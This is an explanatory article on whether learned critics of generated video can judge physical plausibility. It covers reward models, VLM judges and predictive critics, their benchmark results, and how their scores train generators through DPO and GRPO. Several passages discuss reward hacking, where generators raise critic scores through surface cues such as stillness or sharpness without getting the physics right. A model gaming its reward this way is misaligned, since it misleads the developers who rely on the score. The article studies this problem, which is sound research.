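# Can learned critics judge physical plausibility, and what does rewarding them teach?

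## What learned critics are and how their scores become rewards

A learned critic is a neural network that scores videos. Companies and research groups use critics to compare video generators and to choose the best of several clips. They also use critics to train generators. The generator makes clips, the critic scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring clips more likely. Robotics groups use critics in much the same way, with footage of robots attempting tasks. This saves a lot of human labor, since nobody has time to rate every clip from a training run. However, training cannot correct errors that don't affect the score.

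A video generator turns a text prompt, sometimes with a starting image, into a clip. Most current ones work by removing noise. In training, software mixes a real clip with random noise in varying proportions, and the network learns which direction leads from the mixture back to the clip. To make a new video, the generator starts from pure noise and follows its predicted directions for a few dozen steps. Both processes use a compressed form of the video, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The procedure includes no explicit rules about gravity or solid objects. The generator learns what footage tends to look like, including the motion blur and static shots of average web video, according to *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers refine such systems.

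A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video frames along with text, and answers in text. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. VLMs rarely receive every frame of a video. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of Washington and Meta, gave models such as GPT-4.1 eight evenly spaced frames from a five-second clip, or about one every 0.6 seconds. At that spacing, a ball can disappear for a third of a second without being missing from any frame the model receives.

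### Video reward models

The three main kinds of critic are video reward models, VLM judges and predictive critics. A video reward model is trained on pairs of clips in which people have picked the better one, and it learns to give that clip the higher score. It is usually a VLM with a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of words.

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built VideoReward (also called VideoAlign), a learned critic that appears in later experiments. They ran 16,000 prompts through 12 generators, arranged the results into 182,000 pairs, and hired annotators to mark each pair "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" on visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. Annotators did not rate physics separately, so one who noticed a spoon sinking into a solid table might mark the clip down for motion, for visual quality, or not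 at all.

The formula that turns such choices into scores dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it as a way to rank things by paired comparison. If a critic gives clips A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An option that scores one point higher than the other has a chance of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities, and a score of 4 can't be interpreted on its own. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the critic gave it. If people preferred A, the penalty is 0.31 when the critic scores A one point higher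 and 1.31 when it scores A one point lower.

People often can't choose between two clips, and the plain formula doesn't allow for ties. Liu and colleagues used an extension that adds a tie as a third outcome, with a constant that sets how likely ties are. At the value they chose, two clips with equal scores tie with probability two-thirds. A critic they trained without the extension often gave quite different scores to clips that annotators had called equal.

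The formula also doesn't account for why a clip was chosen. If the sharper clip usually has fewer floating cups, a network can get low penalties by scoring sharpness alone. This could easily happen with the VideoReward pairs, because the two clips in a pair always came from different generators and so could differ in every way.

### VLM judges

A VLM judge needs no training on preferences. Someone writes a question ("How physically realistic is this video, from 0 to 9?") and the model answers it. The digit it prints is a very coarse score. When Li and colleagues used that digit to compare pairs of clips, the open-weight model Qwen3-VL gave both clips the same one in about half the pairs. They switched to the expected digit, calculated from the probabilities the model computes before it prints an answer. If it puts 50% on "6", 30% on "7" and 20% on "8", the expected digit is 6.7, or about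 74 on a scale from 0 to 100. With this method, ties fell below 1%.

Yes-or-no questions work the same way. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced VQAScore, which turns a prompt into a question about the image and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of how well VLMs recognize emotions in faces, divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", counting variants such as "Yes" and "yes" together. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, the score is 0.75. A score with many decimals is not necessarily well founded, because it measures how strongly the model favors a word after one particular question, and rewording the question can change it.

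### Predictive critics

A predictive critic scores a video by how well a network can predict it, so it needs neither human ratings nor a question. Recent ones mostly use V-JEPA 2, a network from Meta trained on unlabeled video to fill in hidden parts. An encoder turns a stretch of video into lists of numbers that summarize its content, and a predictor uses the lists for earlier frames to estimate the lists, rather than the pixels, for later ones. *Improving the Physics of Video Generation with VJEPA-2 Reward Signal* (2025) compares the prediction with the encoding of what the generator actually produced, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Low similarity counts as surprise. The rationale, given in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), is that a network that models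 how scenes develop should predict a physically plausible video reasonably well.

Still videos are very easy to predict, so a reward based on prediction error can favor them. *PhysForce* (2026), which uses V-JEPA's prediction error to train an interactive video model, argues that the error measures more than smoothness, because smooth motion still earns a low reward when it departs from the dynamics of real footage. Even so, the system counts errors only in regions where something relevant is changing, and it screens out clips that are static, overly frantic or visually degraded. These safeguards suggest that its designers did not trust the raw error to handle still videos.

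### Three uses of a score

The simplest way to use a critic's score is to select the best of several clips. *Improving the Physics of Video Generation with VJEPA-2 Reward Signal* generates 16 clips for each input and keeps the one with the lowest surprise score. It also uses the score to guide the generator while it makes each clip. Neither use changes the generator's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. After selection, the generator therefore still produces the same mix of good and bad clips on the next request.

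Selection can also choose only from the clips a generator already produces. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this limit with training. If a generator gets a certain collision right once in 20 tries, a batch of 16 contains at least one good clip 56% of the time. If it succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the figure is under 2%. Even when the batch contains a good clip, the critic still has to rank it first.

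Training on preferred pairs changes the generator's weights, usually through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes two clips made from the same prompt and adjusts the generator so that the preferred clip becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original generator. The loss is again the Bradley-Terry formula, but it replaces the critic's score with the logarithm of a ratio, multiplied by a constant. The ratio is the clip's probability under the generator being trained divided by its probability under the frozen copy.

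For generators that work by removing noise, the probability of a finished clip is impractical to compute, so Liu and colleagues instead used how accurately the network predicts the path from noise to that clip. They also relabeled their training pairs with VideoReward's scores, so the generator learned from the critic's ranking of each pair and not directly from the annotators' choices.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses fresh clips. The generator makes a group of them for one prompt, the critic scores each, and every clip receives an advantage:

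advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four clips of a ball rolling off a table score 9, 3, 3 and 1, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so the advantages are +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. The algorithm makes the noise-removal steps behind the first clip more likely and those behind the other three less likely. It caps the size of each update and usually adds a penalty for drifting far from a reference version of the generator. Then it generates a new group and repeats. Real groups are often larger. Li and colleagues used eight clips per prompt, and their reward weighted visual quality and motion quality at 0.5 each and match with the prompt at 1.

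GRPO began with language models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes the changes needed to use it for images and video. Many visual generators follow a fixed path from the initial noise to the finished clip, which leaves no random choices for the algorithm to reinforce. Flow-GRPO, the first successful adaptation, adds a little fresh noise at each step. In its standard form, it also spreads the clip's single score evenly over all the steps, so the signal doesn't show when in the clip an error occurred, such as the half-second in which a cup vanished.

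Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the score differences, so scores of 0.509, 0.503, 0.503 and 0.501 would have given the four clips exactly the same advantages. A critic whose scores barely differ therefore pushes the generator as hard as one whose scores differ widely, even though the small differences may be mostly noise. The survey by Li and colleagues gives a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but skips the division, so nearly equal scores produce almost no update.

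DPO and GRPO raise the score whether or not it measures what people care about. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for VideoReward.

### Generators and robot controllers

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each of its complete outputs a rollout. When the policy is a video generator, a rollout is a clip, and the critic scores it directly.

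A robot controller produces actions, such as moving the gripper two centimeters left, closing it, and lifting. The critic scores a video of what followed. That video may come from a camera, a conventional simulator, or a world model, which is a learned network that predicts how a scene will develop after an action. Here the video is only evidence of the robot's behavior, so different errors matter. Objects don't vanish in real camera footage, but a critic may still reward a robot for picking up the wrong cup. With a world model, both the predicted video and the score can be wrong, and either error may increase the controller's reward.

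### Plausibility and its look-alikes

A video is physically plausible if what it shows could happen in the real world. For example, a video of a dropped tennis ball is implausible if the ball bounces higher each time instead of a little lower.

*PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of 439 generated robot clips. Its plausibility scale covers only the visible contact, motion, deformation and persistence of objects. One prompt described the tea in an ordinary teapot as thick, like molasses. The generator Wan 2.2 made the tea pour like water, and the clip received the highest plausibility mark. That mark is correct because watery tea is physically possible. Raters score the clip's failure to follow the prompt on a separate scale.

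Object permanence is the principle that objects continue to exist, unchanged, when hidden from view. Suppose a clip shows a blue mug sliding behind a cereal box. If someone then lifts the box and the mug is gone or has turned red, the clip violates the principle.

Causality requires that effects have causes and come after them. A video violates causality if a vase shatters just before a football reaches it, or with nothing near it. In *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), expert annotators sorted the glitches in generated videos into categories. The paper gives the example of a piece of ice that sprays water for no visible reason and then grows as it melts.

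A surface cue is a feature, such as sharpness, smoothness or stillness, that often accompanies correct physics but doesn't make the physics correct. A crisp, steady shot of a motionless fruit bowl breaks no physical law, but it doesn't show whether the generator could make an apple fall properly. Milkey and colleagues show a similar case, a nearly motionless robot clip that people rated fully plausible. Stillness is especially suspect because generators already tend to produce it. Li and colleagues note in their survey that limited motion leaves less room for visible mistakes.

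A common test for this sort of knowledge comes from research on infants, who cannot answer questions but tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds looked longer when a tilting screen seemed to pass through a hidden box than when it stopped against the box. To test a critic, researchers pair a possible clip with an impossible one and compare its scores for the two.

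### Measuring a critic

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the critic gives the higher score to the clip that should win. Random guessing would score about 50%. How ties are counted can change the figure drastically. In tests by Li and colleagues, the reward model LiFT produced only ten distinct scores and tied on 61% of pairs. Its accuracy was 19.5% when ties counted as errors and 50.7% when they were left out.

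High accuracy can also have a trivial explanation. If the clips in each pair come from two generators of unequal quality, you can predict many of the human choices from which generator made each clip, without watching the videos.

AUC suits collections whose clips have labels such as "plausible" and "implausible" but are not paired. It is the chance that a random good clip scores above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect critic gets 1. Suppose three good clips score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The good clip scores higher in five of the six good-bad combinations (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

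Youden's J suits yes-or-no verdicts. Zhang and colleagues compute it as the share of real videos that a judge calls realistic minus the share of visibly flawed generated videos that it calls realistic. A judge that accepts 90% of the real clips and 40% of the flawed ones has a J of 50 percentage points. A judge that calls everything realistic has a J of zero, because it accepts all the flawed clips as well as all the real ones.

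These measures make it possible to test whether a critic's score falls when a clip breaks physics but is otherwise unchanged. They can also show whether training generators and robot controllers to raise that score makes them better at handling the physical world, or only at producing surface cues that score well.

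## Tests on pairs of videos that differ in one respect

Developers usually test a video reward model by counting how often it ranks pairs of generated clips the same way people do. High agreement doesn't show which differences affected the model's scores, because clips from different generators differ in many ways, and a critic that measures only sharpness can still match people's rankings.

Even when people are asked to judge only one quality, another can affect their answers. Li and colleagues, who built IsoVRBench, regenerated the motion in some clips, making it worse while keeping the individual frames about as good as before. When raters judged the visual quality of whole clips, they preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs on which they had a preference. When they compared 17 matching pairs of still frames, they never preferred the original. The worse motion had evidently lowered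 their opinion of the picture, so ratings of visual quality may also reflect the quality of the motion.

Some generators also win far more often than others. In VideoGen-RewardBench, a large collection of human preferences, Kling 1.5 won 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 won 16.8%. Li and colleagues tested how well such differences predict people's choices, using a predictor whose only input about each comparison is which two generators made the videos. It picks the generator that won more often against the other in the rest of the data. It matched people's choices 77.4% of the time on VideoGen-RewardBench, 74.1% on GenAI-Bench and 78.2% on VBench-2.0. The best of nine reward models on each benchmark, which did take the videos as input, scored 77.5%, 80.8% and 66.2%.

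These figures don't prove that reward models recognize generators, but there is weak evidence that VideoReward does. On VBench-2.0, it favored the two generators from its training data more than people did, and the two that weren't in that data less. People chose Sora, one of the latter two, in 61.9% of its comparisons, while VideoReward chose it in 47.9%. Li and colleagues note that with only four generators, such a pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

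### Eight controlled changes

IsoVRBench, published in October 2026, avoids this by generating an original clip and degrading it in one known way to make the worse clip, so nobody has to vote on which is better. It has 1,000 pairs for each of eight kinds of change. Three of the changes substitute a weaker generator, which alters many things at once, but Li and colleagues included them because they resemble ordinary preference data.

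The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each critic preferred the original, with ties counted as errors. The "best reward model" is whichever of the nine did best on that row. The last column comes from human raters, who compared 45 pairs of each kind.

| Change | What happens to the clip | Best reward model | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Same frames, segments in a different order | 60.8 | 58.9 | 100 |
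| Frame Hold | A few frames, each frozen until the next | 71.6 | 64.7 | 93 |
| Motion Re-gen | New motion between frames kept from the original | 84.7 | 57.5 | 100 |
| Attribute Edit | One detail of the prompt changed or removed | 78.9 | 71.4 | 98 |
| Reduced Steps | 8 noise-removal steps instead of 50 | 80.5 | 77.1 | 84 |
| Aligned Weak Gen | Smaller generator, same first frame | 76.3 | 69.6 | 98 |
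| Weak Gen (5B) | Smaller generator, same prompt | 89.6 | 85.5 | 98 |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | Smallest generator, same prompt | 81.6 | 76.0 | 100 |

Temporal Shuffle cuts an 81-frame clip, about five seconds long, into six segments of 13 or 14 frames and rejoins them so that none is in its old position, for example in the order 3, 1, 2, 6, 4, 5. If the original shows a glass falling off a counter, the new clip might show it in midair, then on the counter, then in pieces, then falling again. Every frame is as sharp as before, so a critic has to relate the frames to one another to tell which clip is better. Shuffling a nearly motionless clip would change little, so Li and colleagues used the 1,000 originals with the most motion.

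People picked the original every time. VideoReward, the best reward model on this test, did so in 60.8% of pairs, and six of the nine reward models scored at or below 50%. The two general-purpose VLM judges, GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025) and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 58.9% and 57.1%. Ties explain some of the lowest scores, but when Li and colleagues left ties out, the reward models still scored only 43.0% to 61.0%.

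The VLM judges received the evidence they needed to detect the shuffling. Their eight sampled frames were about ten frames apart, and each shuffled segment is longer than that, so the sample included at least one frame from every segment. The frames they scored therefore showed the glass in the wrong position for that point in the video.

PickScore scores each frame independently, so it can't detect a change in their order, and it got 45.0% on Temporal Shuffle. Yet it was the most accurate critic, at 89.6%, when the worse clip came from a smaller generator given the same prompt. Of the kinds of pairs tested, these most resemble ordinary preference data.

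Frame Hold keeps 8 to 12 frames of the original and repeats each one until the next is due. The clip's length doesn't change, but each picture freezes for about half a second before jumping to the next. VideoReward preferred the smooth original in 71.6% of pairs. Excluding ties, VideoScore v1.1 preferred the stuttering clip in 60% of pairs. This may be because a frozen picture contains no motion errors and the critic has learned to reward their absence, but Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

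Giving critics more frames helped them detect stuttering but barely helped them detect shuffling. Going from four frames to the most each critic could accept raised the average score across all eleven by 4.4 percentage points on Frame Hold and 1.5 on Temporal Shuffle. VideoReward was the exception, gaining 16.9 points on Temporal Shuffle to reach 66.1%, the highest score of any critic on that test. GPT-4.1 gained 18.9 points on Frame Hold and lost 6.6 on Temporal Shuffle. Li and colleagues sensibly suggest that dense sampling makes stuttering easy to spot because neighboring frames are identical, while recognizing a shuffle requires relating frames that are far apart in time.

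Someone choosing a critic from published rankings would not learn any of this. Li and colleagues compared nine reward models' rankings on Temporal Shuffle with their rankings on five existing benchmarks, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations ran from −0.15 to +0.37, and none was statistically significant, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. GenAI-Bench ranked the nine in exactly the same order as the Weak Gen (5B) pairs, which test whether a model can tell a large generator from a small one, so its ranking adds nothing to that test. TempCompass was designed to test temporal understanding, but its ranking mostly followed the one from Attribute Edit, which tests whether a video matches its prompt.

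Training can correct this failure. Li and colleagues made 160,000 training pairs with the same eight changes and trained two critics on them. On Temporal Shuffle, the critic that started from an ordinary VLM reached 84.9%, and the one that started from VideoReward reached 89.5%. Both have two billion parameters, so the other critics did not fail because they were too small. The training also improved comparisons between generators, raising VideoReward's agreement with people on VBench-2.0 from 56.3% to 63.5%. In a separate study, people preferred videos from generators trained with the new critics.

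It would be a mistake, though, to read 89.5% as an understanding of events.

 

The test used new prompts but the same kinds of change as in training. Both critics scored at least 99% on six of the eight changes, including Reduced Steps, where people agreed with the label only 84% of the time. A critic that matches the labels more often than people do may have learned to spot traces of the procedure used to make the change. Shuffling also leaves traces, up to five abrupt joins, and a network could learn to detect these without learning the order in which events happen, such as a glass falling before it breaks.

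Frame order is also only a small part of physics. A video of a ball rolling through a brick wall can have all its frames in the correct order, and a pendulum looks normal when the footage runs backward. Testing for errors like the ball's requires clips that show physically wrong events in the correct frame order.

### Two objects under one law

It is hard to tell from a video whether a block slides down a ramp at the right speed, because the answer depends on the friction, the size of the ramp and the frame rate, all of which may be unknown for a generated clip. The benchmark *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, September 2026) avoids this problem by putting two objects in the same scene.

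In one of their setups, two blocks of different mass slide down opposite sides of a tent-shaped ramp. Both sides have the same surface and the same angle θ. Gravity pulls a block of mass m along the slope with a force of mg sin θ, and friction resists with μmg cos θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how much the surfaces grip. Subtracting the friction and dividing by the mass gives the acceleration:

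a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

The mass of a block sliding down a slope cancels out of its acceleration. On a 30-degree slope with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a light block and a heavy one both accelerate at 3.2 meters per second squared and cover one meter in 0.79 seconds. If they start together at the same height, they must arrive together. Changing the frame rate would change the number of frames this takes by the same factor for both blocks. A clip of either block alone could look plausible even if the two blocks take different times.

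Thozhiyoor and colleagues turn the rule into a consistency score:

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

F₁ and F₂ are measurements that should be equal if the physics is right, such as the arrival times of the two blocks. If one block arrives after 20 frames and the other after 22, the score is 1 − 2/42, or 0.95. If the second takes 40 frames, the score is 0.67. Pendulums of different lengths should have different periods, so their score compares ratios, using the rule that a pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length. For projectiles and collisions, the benchmark only checks whether the object that should travel farther does.

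Thozhiyoor and colleagues filmed hundreds of real experiments covering eight phenomena and gave six video generators the first frame of each scene along with a text prompt. The real recordings scored between 0.88 and 1.00 for consistency, depending on the phenomenon. The best generator, Wan2.2-14B, averaged 0.419, ahead of Google's Omni at 0.409 and Veo 3.1 at 0.379. Cosmos-2.5-2B came last with 0.148. All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used set of visual-quality measures, even though Wan2.2-14B was nearly three times as consistent as Cosmos-2.5-2B.

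The averages are low partly because many clips fail completely. Thozhiyoor and colleagues give a zero to any clip in which the objects don't move in roughly the expected direction. In one Cosmos example, the blocks never start sliding. Slightly wrong timing isn't the main cause, since a single clip would score 0.42 under the formula only if one object took almost four times as long as the other. No generator scored above 0.074 on the collision test, where guessing which block should go farther would be right half the time. Omni did much better with the sliding blocks, at 0.852, so the generators' physics is uneven as well as poor.

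*The Flip Test* (November 2026), a newer paired test, supports the same conclusion. It has two Gemini models identify which of several possible outcomes a generated clip shows, and counts a disagreement between them as an error. It reports that the best video generator, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, scored 31.3% on the test's real pairs. Using only the stricter Gemini judge would have raised that score to just 34.7%.

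To test VLMs as judges, Thozhiyoor and colleagues needed clips with wrong physics and nothing else wrong. Nobody can film such clips, and generated clips that violate physics often also have visual glitches that could reveal the answer. So they used a physics simulator to render "anti-physics" videos, such as one where a longer pendulum swings faster than a shorter one and another where a light weight stretches a spring farther than a heavy weight. The VLM received a clip and a short instruction, such as to check the "sliding physics of the two blocks", and answered PASS or FAIL.

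Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, averaging 66.1% across the eight phenomena (rounded up to 67% in the abstract). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.5%, and Qwen models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters scored 54.1% and 50.0%, respectively. In both the Gemini and Qwen families, the model expected to be stronger did worse.

The springs were by far the easiest, with 89.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This fits the results on shuffled frames, since a single frame can show which spring has stretched farther. On the other seven phenomena, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at most 54%. But poor perception of time may not fully explain the low scores. When a solid and a hollow cylinder race down a ramp, a single frame can show which is ahead. The judge also has to tell which is hollow and know that the hollow one should lose, because more of its mass is far from the axis. Gemini 3 Flash scored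 46.5% on this test, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues' PASS/FAIL scores can't show whether a judge misperceived the video or didn't know the physics.

### Possible and impossible versions of a scene

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests four principles that developmental psychologists have studied in infants. They are object permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity (objects don't jump from one place to another) and solidity (objects don't pass through each other). A judge can notice violations, such as a ball passing through a brick, without knowing any mechanics.

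Each scene comes in four versions. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it:

| | Ball changes course | Ball goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Possible | Impossible |
| No brick | Impossible | Possible |

A critic that marks down every brick, or every sudden turn, gets exactly half of these right. To do better, it has to combine the two facts. The benchmark makes that harder by moving the camera away from the object or passing something in front of it, so the critic must also use information from earlier frames. Bordes and colleagues rendered 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each with Unreal Engine, software for making video games. The main set has 1,012 videos in three levels of difficulty, from colored blocks on a tiled floor to suitcases in cluttered surroundings.

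Three people rated each video, and their majority verdict was right 96.4% of the time on the main set. The best VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, with 64.4% on the easy scenes and 54.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 53.8%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL each scored 52.3%. The models' scores are inflated because Bordes and colleagues tried most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. They also told the models in the prompts that the videos came from a simulator and that they should ignore the quality of the simulation.

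Scores depended heavily on the answer format and the number of frames. Some models did better when they had to answer "yes" or "no", and Qwen2.5-VL couldn't follow an instruction to answer with 0 or 1. Most models got worse when they received more frames. Bordes and colleagues also set aside 344 videos with moving cameras. People scored 92.4% on these videos, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.1%. Meta's *Leaderboard* keeps the answers to them private, which makes it harder for a developer to train on them by accident.

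Newer models do only a little better. *PhysTrace* (Yoo, Jung and colleagues, October 2026) reported scores of 59.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 53.6% for GPT-5.4 and 53.5% for Qwen 3.8 when each judged the videos directly. It also found that the "possible" and "impossible" videos were identical in seven of 506 pairs, which is too few to account for scores this low.

Yoo and colleagues got better results from the same models by changing the task. Their method divides a video into overlapping two-second windows. For each window, a VLM describes what should be visible given what has happened so far, and another network scores how well the footage matches the description. The video's score is that of its worst-matching window. With Qwen 3.8 writing the descriptions, the impossible video scored lower than its possible partner in 67.2% of pairs.

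Comparing two versions of a scene is easier than judging one video alone, so the rise from 53.5% to 67.2% overstates the improvement. But the easier format isn't enough by itself, since accuracy fell to 50.4% when Yoo and colleagues removed the record of earlier events. The VLM seems to have needed a record of what had gone behind the box.

Another possibility is that the networks encode violations internally but still give wrong answers. Researchers can check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal features. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that probes on several video generators and video encoders got roughly 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2. For a large V-JEPA 2 model, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports about 58% for telling possible from impossible events and about 98% for sorting the videos into four classes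 by appearance. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but information about the violations is clearly hard for probes to extract. *GEOPHYS* (2026) looks for it in the geometry of the features instead.

Other tests have covered more recent models. *PhysMind* (2026) used pairs of scenes in which the objects start in the same places but differ in a hidden property, such as friction, that changes the outcome. GPT-5.5 got both scenes right in 22.4% of pairs, compared with 22.9% for random guessing. On a task about violated physical principles in *PhysVista* (2026), GPT-6 Sol gave exactly the right answer 20.5% of the time, about the same as the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B at 21.0%. Exact matching is a harsh standard, though, because a model can notice that something is wrong and still fail.

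Scores on rendered videos may also be a poor guide to how well critics judge generated ones. Unreal Engine can remove a ball without adding any other flaw to the picture. When a generator makes a ball disappear, the ball may first blur into the background. A critic could then detect the error from the blur and do better than its IntPhys 2 score suggests. It could also do worse, because a generated clip may have many other flaws that make the physical error harder to detect.

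## Critics compared with human viewers on generated videos

Researchers know which rendered clips are wrong because they put the errors there, but they need people to tell them which generated clips are wrong. The results therefore depend partly on who those people were and what they had to decide. They also depend heavily on which critic the researchers tested and when.

### Sixteen untrained viewers and ten judges

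For Physion-Eval, published in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,486 real clips of simple physical events, such as pouring, cutting and dropping. About 70% are filmed in third person, and the rest are first-person recordings from kitchens. The team gave the first frame and a caption of each clip to five generators (Kling 2.5, Wan 2.2, Sora 2, Hailuo 2.3 and Veo 3.1 Fast), which produced 12,718 videos.

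To compare VLM judges with ordinary viewers, the team picked scenes whose generated versions had clear physical errors and mixed those versions with an equal number of real clips. Sixteen untrained people labeled clips realistic unless they saw a clear error. Nobody saw both the real and the generated version of a scene, and the team cut the first 20 frames of every clip so that glitches at the start wouldn't reveal which clips were generated. Ten VLMs also judged such clips, using a prompt that began, "Does the behavior in this video appear physically realistic or unrealistic?"

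The team scored people and judges with Youden's J, which penalizes both accepting flawed clips and rejecting real ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted about 90% of the flawed first-person clips, so its J on those could be at most about 10 points, even if it accepted every real clip.

On third-person clips, people scored between 24.9 and 37.1 points, depending on the generator, and the best model judge scored 19.1. On first-person clips, people scored between 48.4 and 61.8, and the best model judge scored 9.8. The judges included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025.

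Human viewers were only modestly good at judging the third-person clips. Their J of 25 means that they accepted flawed clips only 25 points less often than real ones, even though the team had chosen clips with clear errors. The gap between viewers and judges on first-person clips is much stronger evidence that people do better. Real and generated clips also differ in ways unrelated to physics, so some viewers may have reacted to a generated look. But the judges had the same clues and still accepted most of the flawed clips.

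Zhang and colleagues tested whether more frames or longer reasoning would improve the models' judgments. On third-person clips from Kling 2.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro's J fell from 13.7 to 8.1 when the rate rose from one to ten frames per second. GPT-5.2 stayed below 4 points on the same clips with 12, 24 or 48 frames. Neither model passed 6 points on first-person clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, where people scored 58.5. Longer reasoning added at most about two points for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The researchers suggest that reasoning takes place largely in language and can't recover details that the model's visual encoder never captured.

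On Veo 3.1 Fast's third-person clips, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could barely tell real clips from flawed ones when the motion was gentle or slow, and did somewhat better with violent or fast events. Generators make more visible mistakes in fast scenes, so the errors there may have been larger.

J counts only the labels "realistic" and "unrealistic". A judge might find one clip more suspect than another but still call both realistic, and J would then show no ability to tell them apart. Low scores on this test could therefore come from poor perception, a reluctance to call anything unrealistic, or both.

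### Missing objects and missing causes

Ninety annotators with degrees in science or engineering separately marked the errors in the generated videos. Two worked on each video, and a third, more senior annotator settled their disagreements. They found at least one error in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person ones. In both kinds, the texture or fine detail of objects often changed abruptly between frames. Failures of object permanence were especially common in the first-person videos.

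The annotators also explained each error, so readers can compare their reasons with a judge's. In one clip, the ice mentioned earlier grows as it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanation cited a shadow that isn't in the video and gave the wrong time for the error. In another clip, objects in a drawer move without being touched, and then the drawer closes by itself. Gemini 3.0 Pro's explanation mentioned erratic movement in the drawer and flickering textures, but not the drawer closing.

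In a third clip, an object shatters just before a bullet reaches it. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote that the object burst with no visible projectile. Zhang and colleagues count this as a hallucination, which seems a little harsh, since the model missed the bullet but correctly identified an effect without a cause. These published examples show that a judge can correctly call a video unrealistic for a reason unrelated to what went wrong, even when prompted to check object permanence and whether actions have plausible effects. There are too few examples to show how often any of this happens.

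A scorer can also give the same number to physically different events. *PhysVidBench* (Sanli, Tezcan and colleagues, 2025) shows three generated clips of a person hitting a nail with a stone. The stone drives the nail into the wood in the first, passes through the nail in the second, and melts before it has any effect in the third. VideoPhy-2 AutoEval, a VLM trained on human ratings, gave all three clips a 3 for physics and a 3 for matching the prompt. The paper calls these scores high, but the human ratings behind VideoPhy-2 run from 1 to 5, so a 3 seems closer to neutral. A generator trained on this score would have received no more reward for the first clip than for the other two.

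### Changing the question

The question "Is this realistic?" is vague, because a judge may mark down a realistic video of a robot dropping a cup just because the robot failed at its task. In PhysicsLENS (October 2026), Milkey and colleagues tested how much the wording matters. They showed ten open-weight VLMs frames from 439 generated robot videos, usually eight per video, and asked in two ways for a rating from 1 to 4.

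The direct question was how physically plausible the video was. The other version had the model count only certain errors: objects that pass through each other, appear or vanish, float, change shape impossibly, or move with nothing touching them. It also had the model ignore whether the robot succeeded and how much movement there was. The table gives the AUC against human ratings for the 320 clips whose prompts matched what the starting image showed.

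| VLM | Direct question | List of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

AUC depends only on how a judge ranks the clips, so these gains don't come from making the models stricter across the board. The frames were the same, so the gains don't come from better input either. Qwen3-VL-32B had evidently extracted a good deal of information from those frames that its answers to the direct question didn't reflect.

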